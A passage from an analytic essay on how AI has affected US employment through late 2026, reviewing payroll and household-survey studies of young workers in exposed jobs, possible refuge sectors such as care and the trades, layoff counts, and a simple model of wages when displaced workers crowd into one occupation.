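The clearest change since then is among people early in their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They followed the same firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

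Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of jobs fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10 per cent. The number of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. That shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 per cent.

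Firms did this mainly by hiring fewer beginners. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at tacit knowledge, the know-how that Polanyi said people cannot put into words. They estimated how much of it each occupation needs by looking at the experience and on-the-job training the occupation requires, and at activities such as coaching and resolving conflicts. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that need more tacit knowledge, even after the researchers accounted for education. This is some of the best current evidence that a human ability is protecting workers as people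 hoped. But it protects workers who already have the ability, and beginners acquire it largely through junior work, which firms are hiring fewer people to do.

Dominski and colleagues studied the same period using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households. They compared occupations whose exposure had risen by different amounts between early 2023 and early 2026. For each rise of about 12 points in exposure, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computing job, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent. Total employment fell by about 2 per cent, which could be chance. The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT showed no decline among the young.

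In this survey, the losses fell mainly on young people without a degree, who have had much less public attention than graduates. Office and administrative jobs accounted for 42 per cent of the estimated decline among the young, while computing and mathematical jobs, where exposure rose most, accounted for 2 per cent. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in exposed occupations rose, but unemployment among graduates who had last worked in those occupations rose by about half a percentage point.

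Other researchers doubt that AI is the cause, or that there is much to explain:

- Some trace the decline to before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. By their estimate, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs has dropped by about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed since the peak in 2020, and about 13 of those points only undid the boom.
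- Education may explain part of it. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs fell from 18 points to 9.
- Remote work may also have made firms less willing to train beginners. Dominski and colleagues found that allowing for how common remote work is, and how that changed, removed up to half of the decline.
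- A larger official survey found much less. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap among the youngest workers was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which could be chance, and 13.2 points in the ADP records.
- According to *In AI-exposed jobs, only the youngest workers are losing ground* (2026), the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between exposure and employment up to August 2025.

Dominski and colleagues also cite Fairlie and Wu, who found no rise in unemployment among recent graduates up to the summer of 2026, and three studies of Nordic administrative records that found little effect on young workers. The graduate result conflicts with the others less than it seems to, because the household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. Someone no office ever hired is therefore not counted as an unemployed office worker. The Nordic results are harder to reconcile,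 since employers there can buy the same AI systems.

Two large American data sets, one from payrolls and one from households, show fewer young people getting into jobs exposed to AI. The size of the decline differs between them, and no study has isolated AI's share of it. In the household survey, the estimated decline was about 3 per cent for the three years ending in late 2025 and about 8 per cent for the three years ending in early 2026, when AI agents were coming into use. This timing suggests that AI may have contributed, but both estimates rest on little data and have wide margins of error.

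### Care, teaching, hospitality and the trades

The number of young workers held up or grew in health care, protective services, transport and food service, which are roughly the fields one would expect to be refuges. But Dominski and colleagues found little sign that people were moving into them from exposed jobs. Linked interviews with the same people showed that fewer young people who had not been working were entering exposed occupations, while the number leaving those occupations had not increased. The adjustment seems to come from where people start work, as it did for the young women who entered the workforce after telephone operators' jobs were automated.

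Health care is the strongest candidate for a refuge. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October reports that health care had added an average of 31,000 jobs a month over the previous year, while the whole economy added an average of 48,000. Home health care gained 11,000 jobs in October. An ageing population drives this growth, so although the figures show that a displaced clerk could probably find care work, they don't show that AI has created any.

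Hospitality employment has been much less steady. Leisure and hospitality added 42,000 jobs in August and lost 13,000 in October. It lost another 31,000 in November, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Imas expects the relational sector, where buyers want a human, to grow as cheaper goods leave people with money to spare. That can hardly have begun for the average employee, because hourly pay rose by 3 per cent in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7 per cent.

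In the Chicago figures, dishwashers' pay rose by 36 per cent between 2019 and 2024 and hotel and household cleaners' pay by 35 per cent, among the largest increases in the study, while employment in both occupations fell by 8 per cent. If workers had been crowding into these low-paid service jobs, employment would have risen and pay would have fallen. More likely, people left for other work and employers had to raise pay to fill the gaps.

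The evidence on teaching is thin. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that local government education gained jobs in August 2026, but one month is too short to show a trend. The Chicago study includes a few college subjects, all of which Frey and Osborne rated as very safe. The number of economics lecturers fell by 6 per cent and their pay rose by 12 per cent, while the number of business lecturers fell by 3 per cent and their pay rose by 8 per cent. Both pay rises were far smaller than most people's. These jobs depend on student numbers and university budgets as well as on technology, so they are weak evidence about primary schools.

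In the building trades, the number of roofers and of cement masons each grew by 5 per cent, and their pay rose by 25 and 23 per cent respectively. Frey and Osborne had put the probability of automating both jobs at 0.9 or higher. But the number of roofers' helpers fell by 42 per cent between 2019 and 2024. As in offices, beginners fared worse than skilled workers, although chatbots could not do the helpers' physical work.

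### The labour market in late 2026

Unemployment is not rising, and the share of adults in work is not falling. Both would probably be happening if machines had already displaced workers on a large scale. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026. Among people aged 25 to 54, few of whom are studying or retired, 80.7 per cent had a job (Berger, 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). The share was the same in December 2025 (Scheid, 2026).

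Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. This is a poor reason for alarm, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in its employer survey as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000 jobs. Berger argues that the labour supply is now growing so slowly that a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month can keep unemployment steady, and that occasional months of job losses are normal. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The national total cannot separate their effects from any effect of AI.

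Counts of layoffs are more directly tied to AI but have their own faults. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares Goldman Sachs estimates of 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI and 319,000 construction jobs from building data centres. The layoffs run from May 2023 to October 2026 and amount to about one for every 800 Americans now in work. Only about 1,200 came in October, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

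The layoff count includes only cuts where the company named AI as a reason. Executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention it when it was the reason. The count also misses reductions in hiring, where the payroll and household data show the largest change. In August, Goldman described the effect of AI on hiring as clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

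The two Goldman figures can't meaningfully be subtracted from each other, because the layoffs are a running total and many of those workers have presumably found other jobs. The construction figure is the number of jobs above the normal trend at one time, and it had been 212,000 in June, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Goldman research. The summary notes that these jobs are temporary and may disappear when the buildings are finished. They also suit electricians and labourers better than customer service staff, so a displaced office worker would have to retrain to take one, and the refuge might last only a few years.

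Workers who do lose their jobs suffer considerably. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that those aged 35 and over are hurt most, with job searches lasting about five weeks longer. This is consistent with the finding that experienced workers as a group are doing well, because few of them have lost their jobs. Those few have more to lose than beginners do.

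### When a refuge fills up

Even a refuge with plenty of work can become a poor one if too many people need it at once. How far pay falls depends on the wage elasticity of labour demand, which is the percentage change in the number of workers employers want when pay rises by 1 per cent. If it is −1, a 1 per cent rise in pay reduces the number wanted by about 1 per cent. Writing the elasticity as ε, and holding everything else equal:

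new pay ÷ old pay = (new workforce ÷ old workforce)^(1/ε)

Suppose displaced workers raise the number of home care aides by half and ε is −1. Employers then spend the same total on wages as before but divide it among more people, so the median aide's pay falls by a third, from $35,800 a year to about $23,900. An ε of −1 may be realistic for home care, because a state that spends a fixed sum on it through Medicaid behaves this way.

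How far pay falls depends on the elasticity. It falls by 18 per cent if the elasticity is −2, meaning that families and agencies hire many more aides when aides become cheaper, and by 56 per cent if it is −0.5. Minimum wages would stop pay from falling that far, but some of the newcomers would then find no work.

If an ageing population also wanted 18 per cent more care at the old rate of pay, the growth the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects over ten years, pay would fall by 21 per cent instead of a third. But that growth would take a decade, and displaced workers could arrive much sooner.

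A 50% increase in the number of aides would be large but not absurd. The bureau's projections imply that there are about 4.7 million aides, so the increase would require about 2.35 million more. Two in five of the 6.1 million exposed workers whom Manning and colleagues judged badly placed to change jobs would be enough.

So far there is hardly any sign of workers crowding into the jobs where AI is least useful, which would raise employment and weaken pay in those jobs. In the Chicago study, pay rose by 25 per cent in the occupations where AI is least useful and by 22 per cent in those where it is most useful. Employment in the first group was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2019. In the ADP records, which run to June 2026, the starting pay of young new hires has no obvious relationship with exposure to AI, although a flood of applicants should affect starting pay first. People who stayed with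 the same employer got slightly smaller raises in more exposed jobs than in less exposed ones, the opposite of what crowding would produce.

These records may miss some crowding because they cover only base pay, not tips, overtime or bonuses, and the ADP sample has relatively few hotel and restaurant workers. Pay also adjusts slowly, since employers rarely cut the wages of people they already employ. But the main reason for the lack of crowding is probably that few people have yet had to look for a refuge. Taxi drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10 per cent when Uber entered a city, which shows that pay can drop when many people can start the same work at once.

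### Whether the shelter will last

Employment figures can rule out mass displacement so far, and they can reveal smaller changes, such as fewer beginners in office jobs. They are a much weaker guide to whether care work or roofing will still employ people when machines are better. Nobody yet sells a robot that can bathe a frail person safely, so today's hiring cannot show whether employers would still want aides if they could buy one. Even software adoption is far from complete, with CFi.CN putting the share of American firms using AI at 25 per cent.

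Rising pay would not settle the matter either, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can climb for a long time before they collapse. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reports that Goldman's economists expect full employment to last through 2027 and displacement to have a larger effect in later years. This is also a forecast, and current data neither confirm nor rule it out.

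More useful evidence comes from occupations where employers can already choose between a person and a cheap machine. Interpreters and translators have the highest AI applicability score of the 70 occupations in the Chicago study. Between 2019 and 2024 their number fell by 9 per cent and their pay rose by 14 per cent, well below the average rise for any of the study's groups. Most of them still had jobs, but their pay had fallen relative to that of other workers.

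Customer service has fared worse. It requires patience and tact, but a chatbot can now do it at any hour. Employment in customer service fell by 7 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and recent losses have fallen heavily on young workers. Among the most exposed quarter of occupations in the household survey, customer service representatives account for 35 per cent of the young workers lost between early 2023 and early 2026.
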